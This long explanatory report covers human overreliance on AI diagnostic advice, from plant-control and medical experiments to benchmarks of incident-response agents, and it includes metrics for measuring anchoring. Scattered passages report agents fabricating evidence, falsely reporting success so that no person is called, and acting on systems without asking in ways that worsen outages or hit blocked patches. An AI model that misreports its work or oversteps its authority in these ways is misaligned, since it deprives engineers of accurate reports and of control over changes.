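Half of the 88 students in the second experiment received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20%) who had never seen it fail. The students who saw the early failure also checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings for correct diagnoses, compared with 92% in the other group. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it got later faults right, but they kept checking as carefully as before. The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure, five or 20, made no significant difference.

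So one bad experience did more to reduce errors than the explicit warning all 88 students had received. This is compatible with the conclusion about training in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, because the early failure didn't eliminate the errors. The bigger uncertainty is how long the benefit lasts. These sessions took a few hours, but an engineer might see an agent's diagnoses for months between memorable failures.

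The benefit also seems to be specific to the kind of failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with 24 students and the same kind of simulation. During training, half the students met two faults that the aid did not report, while the others only heard that failures were possible. In the main session, the aid missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis. At the first miss, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning also overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had met such failures in training. By the second miss, the two groups were almost level, since everyone had now experienced this kind of failure.

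But when the aid displayed its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, divided about equally between the groups. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault did not conclude that it could also misidentify one. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but paid no more attention to the plant when the aid reported no fault. An on-call team that has experienced an alert failing to fire may therefore be no better prepared for a confident diagnosis of the wrong service. A drill meant to give responders practice at catching wrong diagnoses has to include one.

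Among students who had never seen a wrong diagnosis before, the share who followed one ranged from 20% to 74% across these experiments. Their checking habits may explain some of this variation. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, the aid diagnosed the earlier faults correctly, so incomplete checking did no harm. During those faults, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it opened 49%.

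### Doctors and wrong advice from an AI model

The messages in the plant experiments were short and named one of a handful of faults, whereas modern agents write paragraphs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

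The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with flawed recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the flawed recommendations did no harm in those three, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. The loss was presumably even larger among the doctors who read the advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

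The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the help the other group got from right advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that it had no untrained group either. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice could still mislead these doctors after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped. The model used, ChatGPT-4o, is now old, but this matters less because the researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves.

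*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision about tenfold, while incorrect support made participants significantly less accurate than they were on their own. Written cases leave out most of the pressure of real work, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports signs of overreliance when doctors received suggestions during simulated consultations.

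The most quoted figures come from a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

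Those drops are very large, but they are again measured against readings made with good advice, not against radiologists working alone. The readings also had no consequences for patients. The study is good evidence that experts will follow a wrong suggestion, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so in a clinic.

An AI can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without the AI. Similarly, a diagnosis that discusses the connection pool at length and never mentions the network might discourage an engineer from checking the network.

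Some of this effect may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A team that worries about engineers deferring to the agent should probably also worry about them deferring to a senior colleague who offers the first guess.

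### Why the pathologists came to so little harm

A recent trial with lung pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, had a much better result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists examined 658 cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI model's prediction shown and once without. The tasks included deciding whether a tumour was malignant and identifying where a cancer had started before it spread. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it, and the median time per diagnosis fell by 18.3%.

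The pathologists saw 5,264 predictions, of which 120 were wrong. Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm, so at most one in ten wrong predictions led to harm by that definition. A strict definition will miss some harm, but the total would have to be many times larger to cancel a gain of roughly 450 correct diagnoses.

The pathologists made far more errors by disregarding the AI when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. With its help they still got about 437 diagnoses wrong. The AI's prediction was wrong in at most 120 of those, so they had been shown the correct answer in at least 317. Doctors did something similar in a trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez reviews. GPT-4 scored a median of 92% by itself, but doctors with access to it scored only 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. Measures that make responders more sceptical of an agent could easily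 make this problem worse.

The pathologists saw few wrong predictions, which limited the total harm but does not explain why they resisted most of the errors they did see. In the other experiments, people often followed wrong advice even when it was rare.

| Experiment | Wrong advice shown | People who went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues, automatic proposals | 1 route in 4 | 40% |
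| Bahner and colleagues | 1 diagnosis in 12 | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 1 diagnosis in 19 | 43% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 prediction in 44 | Harm in at most 10% of cases with a wrong prediction |

The last row counts harmed observations and the others count people, so only the rough size of the difference means anything.

Ease of checking is a more promising explanation. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can verify its output easily, such as by looking at a marked spot on an image. Verifying a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A pathologist has the tissue in view and examines it as part of the job. But the radiologists in the mammogram study also had the image in front of them, and when the suggestion was wrong, most of their ratings were wrong too. Seeing the evidence was evidently not enough, which fits with the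 plant students who opened the right readings and learned nothing from them.

Expertise also helps somewhat. The eight pathologists were board-certified specialists doing their own job, while the plant operators were students with a day's practice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners, but still followed them more than half the time.

Beginners who defer more aren't necessarily biased, however. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested doctors on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Their agent's first choice was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for a senior one. A junior who can't tell the agent's good answers from its bad ones would therefore do better by adopting all of them, though the senior specialist would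 do slightly worse. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models likewise helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood disorders but didn't help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

Beginners may also be unable to tell whether an AI's influence is making them more or less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Students in both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. So asking junior engineers whether the agent helped them would show that it had changed their minds, but perhaps not whether the change was an improvement.

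Another possible explanation is that the pathologists saw a real model's mistakes, while most of the other studies used mistakes chosen by the researchers. A real model may go wrong on tissue that is hard for everyone, and it can't mislead a pathologist who would have got the case wrong anyway. It may also make mistakes that a specialist finds absurd. The plant study used a fault that nearly every student could diagnose unaided, so a wrong diagnosis from the aid could mislead nearly all of them. If this explanation is right, experiments with seeded errors measure how badly people *can* be misled, and the everyday rate depends on how often a model errs on cases that people would have got right without it.

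### From control rooms to production systems

None of these experiments tested on-call engineers, so their percentages are at best a rough guide to how engineers would behave. Suppose the online shop's agent is wrong in 20 of every 100 incidents. If its engineers behaved like the plant students who had never seen the aid fail, they would follow between 4 and 15 of those wrong diagnoses, which at 20 minutes each would add 80 minutes to five hours of outage. If they behaved like the students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start, they would follow about one of the 20.

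The kinds of errors people made seem more likely to carry over to incident response than the error rates. An engineer can hold alternatives to a higher standard than the agent's answer, as the pilots did, or open a graph without registering what it shows. Distraction makes this more likely. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links poor monitoring of automation to manual tasks competing for the operator's attention. An engineer who is also answering support staff and updating the status page is in that situation.

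In some respects an engineer has a harder job than the students had. The students' plant could fail in nine ways, each with its own symptoms, and the readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A large software system has no such list of faults, and its symptoms are often as ambiguous as the shop's exhausted connection pool. The AI system's diagnosis also comes with a written argument. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer, but found no direct test of this. Links to the underlying queries, like those the Amazon team's agent provides, are little help with something the agent never looked at.

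Engineers also have advantages. They may have worked on a system for years, and colleagues can join the investigation, whereas the students worked alone. Colleagues provide less protection against a wrong diagnosis if they have all read it first. The eight pathologists agreed with one another much more often with the AI's help, which is good when the AI is right but means they may make the same mistake when it is wrong.

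The students also found out quickly when they had ordered the wrong repair, because a repair took 60 seconds and the warning light stayed red after a wrong one. The shop's rollback takes 20 minutes, and even then a few lingering errors are easy to explain away.

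## Judging how often the first diagnosis will be wrong

The estimate for the online shop assumed that its agent is wrong in 20 of every 100 incidents. Many agents do worse in published tests, and scores vary so much between tests that no team can safely rely on a published error rate. A team has to work out the rate for its own agent and incidents, and it helps to know what kinds of mistakes to expect.

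### The mistakes agents make

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested six open-source language models on 48,000 simulated failures in two software systems. Each time, the model received the alerts from a single fault and ranked three possible causes, either immediately or after investigating with simple tools. The researchers identified 16 types of reasoning failure from 170 of the answers, then had a stronger model, GPT-5, look for them in 3,073 runs. On a sample of 30 runs, GPT-5's verdicts agreed closely with human ones.

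The average run contained about five failures. Six of the 16 types are easy to imagine in the checkout incident.

| Failure | What the shop's agent might do |
|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cite a log entry about unreturned connections that does not exist |
| Insufficient evidence | Blame the deployment because the connection pool is exhausted, which a network fault would also explain |
| Wrong order of events | Blame a deployment at 01:58 for errors that began at 01:55 |
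| Confused source | Blame the database because the errors mention it |
| Anchoring | Settle on the deployment and never compare the zones |
| Failure to update | Go on blaming the deployment after the rollback has failed |

*LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a University of Waterloo team's summary of its own project, reports that fabricated and insufficient evidence were the most common failures. Anchoring was among the four failures that best predicted a wrong answer. When a model anchored, it was at least 45% less likely to name the right cause. Some of that gap may come from hard incidents, which could make a model more likely both to anchor and to be wrong.

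Riddell and colleagues define anchoring as fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives, so their term also covers premature closure. When an agent reaches a diagnosis this way, a responder who anchors on it is relying on an answer the agent never seriously tested.

The models were often more accurate when the researchers withheld traces. With traces, they concentrated on calls between programs and overlooked other connections, such as where each program was running. An agent that did this at the shop could easily miss that all the failing servers were in one zone.

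The models in this study were fairly weak. The best one ranked the right component and type of fault first in 31% of failures in the simpler system and under 4% in the larger one. But stronger models make some of the same mistakes. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on 90 failures in a live test system, and in some runs added brief, harmless faults as background noise. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly they found as the cause, even when it was noise. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the noise the agent was investigating.

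In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his work keeping Claude running, Palcuie describes a similar problem in outages at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To produce each new piece of text, a language model reuses intermediate results from all the text before it, and the servers keep these results in a cache. If the servers lose the cache, they have to process whole prompts again. On the graphs, requests roughly double at the moment the errors appear. Claude repeatedly mistakes this for a rise in demand and recommends adding servers, when the engineers should be finding out what happened to the cache.

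Palcuie had corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says a note in its standing instructions deals with this particular pattern, but Claude still mistakes correlation for causation in other situations. He also says the capacity explanation immediately sways people new to the team, while he has seen this outage too often to overlook the cache.

He does value the tool, however. On New Year's Eve he asked Claude to look into a burst of server errors. It found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, traced them to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created the same way, and concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. On his own, Palcuie would have filed a bug report. He considers Claude superhuman at gathering data but unreliable at interpreting it. He gave the talk in March 2026, so newer models may do better. This is also one engineer's account, and he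 doesn't give a count of how often Claude was right, though an employee has little reason to exaggerate the faults of his company's product.

Some developers design their agents to start with a favoured hypothesis. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a team that uses Claude as the first responder when its systems for building and testing software fail. Before each investigation, Claude reads a log of past incidents and their causes, so its first hypothesis starts from recent failures. This is usually sensible, but after three capacity shortages in a month, such an agent might be quicker to see a fourth. Anthropic says that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, but gives no accuracy rate.

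### Scores on published tests

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark with IBM in which an agent must use saved data from an incident to identify the components responsible. People wrote its 59 incidents based on real events, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on new tests for agents. When Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced the benchmark in May, all the leading models scored below 50%. By late November the best model had reached 56%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, which lists the current scores.

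*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) also uses saved data, from six systems. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a live system like *SREGym*'s, but about sixty faults arrive over an hour, and about six are usually active at once. In *Causely*, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without their own company's product, which gives agents a map of how a system's parts depend on one another.

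| Test | Models or agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.6 Sol, Step 5 Preview, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Scores of 56%, 56% and 53% |
| *From General Agents to RCA Experts* | GPT-5.5 in three different agent programs | 9%, 17% and 51% of first answers right |
| Clark and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | 38% to 73% of diagnoses right |
| Tian and colleagues | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% to 49% of faults located |
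| Dalal and colleagues (run by the vendor) | Claude Code, Codex, and HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet or Gemini | 75% right without the product, 100% with it |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The Artificial Analysis score, for example, rewards an agent for naming every responsible component without naming any others, so 56% does not mean the agent fully diagnosed 56% of the incidents.

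The program around a model matters as much as the model. GPT-5.5 was right five times as often in the best of the three programs, OpenAI's Codex, as in the worst. Even with Codex, accuracy ranged from 23% on one simulated online shop to 67% on another. Newer models are not reliably better at this work. GPT-6 Astra took fewer steps per task than any other model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard but did not rank in the top three.

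Overlapping faults make diagnosis much harder. In the test by Tian and colleagues, a set of fixed rules with no language model located 36% of the faults, more than all but two of the AI configurations. The test was deliberately harsh. An agent had less than two minutes per run, and few real services suffer sixty faults in an hour. A team whose incidents mostly come one at a time should expect better results, except perhaps when several faults do overlap.

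The vendor's result deserves the most caution. Dalal and colleagues ran 72 trials on a demonstration application, using one scenario with a fault and one without. A perfect score on that test is weak evidence about performance on a large company's systems. A more useful finding is that some agents reported incidents in the scenario without a fault, an error that a benchmark with a fault in every case would miss. The product stopped one agent from doing this but only halved the problem in Codex.

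How researchers mark the answers also affects the score. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the cause of a cloud incident from a report, notes that engineers often describe a cause as "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence. Models tend to repeat A, which is already in the report, and miss B. In one case the model correctly identified that file uploads had failed but attributed this to a generic backend problem, when the cause was a load balancer configuration change. The automatic marking still gave it a high score. The shop's agent could earn credit in the same way for reporting that the connection pool was exhausted, although acting on its diagnosis would waste 20 minutes.

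An agent can also reach the right answer without good evidence. *DataTrace* (2026) cites research on the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark in which many correct identifications had no proper support in the data. These lucky guesses raise the agent's score but give a responder no evidence to check.

### The incidents that reach a person

Even an accurate figure for a team's own incidents can mislead if people see only some of them. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to incidents first and call a person only when they are stuck. He says companies built their alerts and on-call rotas around the scarcity of human attention. They set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss early signs of trouble. An agent can look at every small anomaly, close the false alarms and fix what it can. Engineers get more sleep, and when something new happens, the evidence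 is already assembled for them. Tane is building a company on this idea, but the benefit would be real for anyone who has been woken by a false alarm.

However, the agent then escalates the incidents that are hardest for it. Suppose its first diagnosis is right in 86 of 100 incidents. It resolves 80 without help, including 78 that it diagnosed correctly, and escalates the other 20, of which it diagnosed only eight correctly. The engineers who handle the escalations therefore see a correct diagnosis 40% of the time, although the agent is 86% accurate overall. If they trust its diagnoses as much as the overall figure would justify, they will anchor on a diagnosis that is usually wrong.

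These numbers are invented, but agents do seem to lose accuracy on unfamiliar problems. Clark and colleagues compared failures from older benchmarks with kinds of failure those benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. Without background noise, Claude Code's diagnoses were right in 74.5% of runs on the older problems and 38.5% on the new kinds, while Codex fell from 76.5% to 25.6%. Only 13 problems were of the new kinds, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

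An escalated diagnosis can still be right, because agents sometimes find the cause but can't fix it. In the same study, the agents failed to repair between 11% and 32% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly. A false report of success is more worrying for Tane's plan, which relies on the agent to notice that it is stuck, because an agent that makes this mistake will not call anyone. An IBM and UC Berkeley analysis of 310 records of agents working on incidents uses a list of failure types that includes this mistake.

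Tane suggests that teams try the idea on their noisiest alert, the one everyone dismisses without reading. The agent posts its findings before any engineer looks, and after two weeks the team counts how often the engineers concluded anything the agent had not. This test would probably make the agent look more accurate than it is, because engineers may agree with its findings only because they have anchored on them. An alert that everyone ignores also consists mostly of false alarms, and the agent's accuracy on those is weak evidence of its accuracy on the incidents that would still reach a person.

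In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replies to Tane. He expects that some teams will put agents on call and that the agents will often succeed. To do so, the agents must be allowed to change the system without asking first. He argues that an agent will one day meet a problem it can't solve, try to fix it anyway and make it worse. The people who arrive late will have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how the two interact. He can even imagine them fighting an agent that keeps trying to fix the problem.

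Some evidence already supports this fear. Tian and colleagues measured how much customer traffic failed or ran slowly, compared with a run in which nobody intervened. Four of the methods increased that amount by between 24% and 51% when they used Kimi K2.5, but reduced it when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. In another run, Claude Code identified the service at fault but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety rules blocked. It reached the correct rollback too late to count.

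The risk depends partly on how the agent is built. Clark and colleagues credit one agent's high repair rate to its habit of undoing failed changes before trying others, which would also leave engineers fewer of them to clean up. An agent that can only read data makes no changes, but the diagnoses it escalates can still be wrong more often than its overall record suggests.

### From a track record to one incident

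Responders can use a record of past diagnoses to judge how far to trust the current one. In the checkout incident, such a record could help them estimate how likely the agent is to be right that the deployment is the cause.

The answer depends first on how often deployments cause incidents like this one. Ghosh and colleagues' 2022 study of a large cloud service, which Tian and colleagues used to choose their faults, attributed 27.0% of serious incidents to code bugs, 13.2% to deployment problems and 12.5% to configuration bugs, or about 53% in total. Many of those bugs were probably old, but a deployment within minutes of the trouble makes a new bug more likely, so 50% is a reasonable starting point.

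The remaining information comes from the agent's record. Suppose the agent blames the deployment in 90% of the incidents that a deployment caused and in 40% of those with another cause. The table applies these rates to 2,000 incidents. Its last row also takes into account the shop's telemetry, which shows that the errors began before the deployment. Suppose this happens in 5% of the incidents that the deployment caused and in 90% of the others.

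| | Deployment to blame | Something else to blame |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The agent blames the deployment | 900 | 400 |
| The agent blames the deployment, and the errors began before it | 45 | 360 |

The agent blames the deployment 1,300 times and is right in 900 of them, or 69%. In 405 of those 1,300 cases, a graph shows that the errors began before the deployment, and the agent is right in only 45 of these, or 11%. The diagnosis raises the probability that the deployment is at fault from 50% to 69%, but seeing that the errors began first changes it much more, lowering it to 11%.

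The earlier calculation for this incident started from the agent's stated confidence of 80%. This one uses the agent's record instead, so it works even if nobody knows whether the stated confidence can be trusted. It assumes that the agent ignored the time the errors began. If the agent had noticed the time and still had strong reasons to blame the deployment, 11% would be too low.

How often the agent wrongly blames the deployment (40%) matters as much as how often it catches a bad one (90%). An agent that blamed the latest deployment every time would catch all the bad deployments and be right in half of these incidents, but the responder would learn nothing from its diagnosis. If an agent still caught 90% of bad deployments but wrongly blamed the deployment in only 10% of the other incidents, it would be right 90% of the time when it blamed one. The mix of incidents also matters. At a company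 where deployments cause only a quarter of such incidents, the original agent would be right 43% of the time when it blamed the deployment.

A team can estimate these rates by running the agent on old incidents with known causes. It should count separately how often the agent wrongly identifies a deployment as the cause. If the agent keeps a log of past incidents, as Anthropic's does, the team must first remove the test incidents from the log, or the agent may look up the answers.

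### Asking a second agent

A responder who doubts a diagnosis might ask a second agent. If the second agent had the same track record as the first and made its mistakes independently, its agreement would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right from 69% to 84%. But two agents that read the same data are likely to make the same mistakes. Both would see the exhausted connection pool and blame the deployment.

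If the second agent agrees with a correct accusation 95% of the time and with a false one 90% of the time, its agreement raises the probability that the accusation is correct only from 69% to 70%. Disagreement would lower that probability to 53%, but it would be rare.

Agents have shared mistakes like this in practice. Clark and colleagues repeatedly ran two agents, Stratus and Claude Code, on one of their problems, in which a faulty disk caused occasional read errors. In every run, the agent blamed the application's error handling and did not suggest examining the disk. A responder who compared the two agents' answers would have found reassuring agreement on the wrong cause. Palcuie's account also suggests that Claude would usually give the same answer if asked about the same graph again.

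A second agent is more useful if it examines something that the first one did not. At the shop, an agent with access only to the network data would not see the deployment, so it could not blame it, and might notice that one zone was having problems. A person who opens the graph of errors by zone gets the same benefit.

### How accurate the agent needs to be

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on what a wrong diagnosis costs. Suppose that a right diagnosis saves 20 minutes compared with working without the agent, and a wrong one costs 50. The cost is higher here than the 20 minutes of the shop's rollback because responders may also spend time defending the diagnosis, and then have to start again. If *p* is the share of diagnoses that are right, the agent saves time on average when

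20*p* > 50(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must exceed 50/70, or about 71%. If a wrong diagnosis cost only 20 minutes, the agent would need to be right just over half the time.

An agent that is right 75% of the time narrowly passes this test. Over 100 incidents it saves 1,500 minutes and wastes 1,250, a gain of 2.5 minutes per incident, but a quarter of the incidents run 50 minutes longer than they would have without it. For a shop that loses the same amount of money every minute, that is a small improvement. For a hospital, or a company whose customers tolerate short outages but leave after long ones, the agent could easily do more harm than good.

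The calculation assumes, not quite accurately, that responders follow every diagnosis and lose the full 50 minutes to every wrong one. In the first plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 43% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. If responders followed wrong diagnoses at that rate and lost no time on the errors they caught, the agent would need to be right only about 52% of the time. Some failures are also fixed despite a wrong first diagnosis. The agents that Clark and colleagues tested repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had first misdiagnosed, sometimes because a standard remedy happened to work and sometimes because they saw the failure persist and tried something else.

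The agent is right in 86 of 100 incidents, and following its diagnosis every time would save about ten minutes per incident. But some engineers see only the 20 incidents it escalates, where it is right 40% of the time, and following it would add an average of 22 minutes to each of those. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for that 40% is wide, from about 22% to 61%. Even 61% is below the 71% accuracy above which following the agent saves time, so these engineers would do better to begin their own investigation than to act on its diagnosis unchecked.

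## Testing whether responders anchor

Even if a team knows how often its agent is wrong, it still has to find out how its engineers respond when that happens. Asking them is unreliable because people are poor judges of their own vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it had a silent defect that the available checks did not catch. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and when they missed one, they were often highly confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they only realized they weren't checking properly when an output turned out to be wrong.

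Questions about trust have a similar weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, points out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right. Speed is no better as a sign of success, because an engineer who had anchored on a wrong diagnosis would also say the system was quick. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent for software incidents, includes interviews with six on-call engineers, partly about how quickly the agent got them to a first hypothesis they could act on.

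### Before and after the advice

The clearest sign of harm is a responder giving up a right answer. To detect this, researchers need the responder's own first judgement, the AI's advice and the responder's final judgement. When the first judgement and the advice disagree and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible.

| First judgement | AI's advice | Final judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
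| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Bad advice overturned a good judgement |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The responder resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Good advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The responder rejected good advice |

The overturn rate measures how often a responder whose first judgement was right ends up wrong after the agent gives wrong advice. It needs to be paired with the share of wrong first judgements that good advice corrected, because a responder who ignores the agent completely has an overturn rate of zero but gets no benefit from the agent.

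*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the first judgement and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. The overturn rate also misses some cases of bad advice being followed, because a diagnosis can be wrong in many ways. For example, when the network is at fault, an engineer might first suspect the database, then follow the agent's incorrect diagnosis and switch to the deployment. This case isn't counted because the engineer was wrong both before and after the advice.

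Collecting a first judgement is a bigger problem, because an engineer who has just written down a diagnosis is in a different position from one who opens a ticket and finds the agent's diagnosis already there. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again. An overturn rate from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence about anchoring on a *first* diagnosis.

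If the judgement is a number, researchers can also measure how far it moved. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For example, a responder to the checkout incident might initially think there is a 30% chance that the deployment is to blame, then raise that to 60% after seeing the agent's estimate of 80%. The weight of advice would be (60 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the responder ignored the agent's estimate, and 1 means the responder adopted it.

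Knowing only that the final answer was close to the agent's would be less informative. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the person may have moved a long way towards the advice or started close to it.

If the responder's first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, a small change can produce a very large weight. A responder who goes from 78% to 84% after the agent says 80% gets a weight of 3, for a change of only six points. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the advice is less than five units from the first estimate and cuts off the remaining weights at 0 and 1. This keeps a few extreme values from dominating the average, but it also hides people who deliberately move away from the advice.

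A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If the agent is as accurate as the responder and makes its errors independently, moving halfway towards its advice is about right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, which suggests that the usual mistake is giving advice too little weight.

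### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues collected first judgements two weeks before showing the AI's advice, instead of immediately before. They had 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts then repeated the task with a prediction from a real AI model on the screen. In both rounds, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

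The exact percentage matters less to a patient than whether it reaches 25%, the level a laboratory needs for one common type of DNA sequencing. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates the experts made with the AI, the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right alone became wrong too. The study reports this as a 7% overturn rate. In another 29 cases, the AI was right and the expert corrected a mistake.

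The 7% is easy to misread because its denominator is all 560 estimates, including many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Bad advice could overturn a good judgement only when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. If that was true of only 140 estimates, for example, the rate would be 27%. The plant experiments counted only people who had seen a wrong diagnosis, so their rates of 20% to 74% are not directly comparable with this 7%.

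The figure may also be too high. An expert who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later without any AI. The study had no second round without the AI to measure how often this happens, so some of the 38 reversals and some of the 29 corrections may be ordinary variation in the experts' estimates.

Time pressure did not change the overturn rate, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. The overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but there were only 19 estimates in each group and they varied widely, so that difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted its figure), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

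That scale is a modified weight of advice, which divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final estimate and the advice. It is always between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If a responder starts at 30%, hears 80% from the agent and drops to 10%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.4. The modified one is 20/(20 + 70), or 0.22, as if the responder had partly followed the agent. Wavering unrelated to the advice also pushes it above zero.

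Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped them into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each band. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the figure for beginners is uncertain. Reliance also fell slightly as experts' confidence in their unaided estimates rose, but it increased with their confidence in the estimates they made with the AI's help. An engineer who feels more confident after reading the agent's diagnosis may simply have moved closer to it.

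The researchers also estimated that the experts' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their final figures and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.44, which they interpret as moderate anchoring. The evidence is weaker for anchoring in the stricter sense of giving the AI more weight than it deserves. The AI's weight was less than half, and the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

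The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that the experts could partly tell good predictions from bad ones but still moved towards the bad ones. But some of the gap would appear even if they had ignored the AI. An unusually poor first estimate tends to be followed by a better one, and when the AI is close to the truth, a better estimate is also closer to the AI. A repeat round without the AI would have helped measure this effect too.

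### When the diagnosis is not a number

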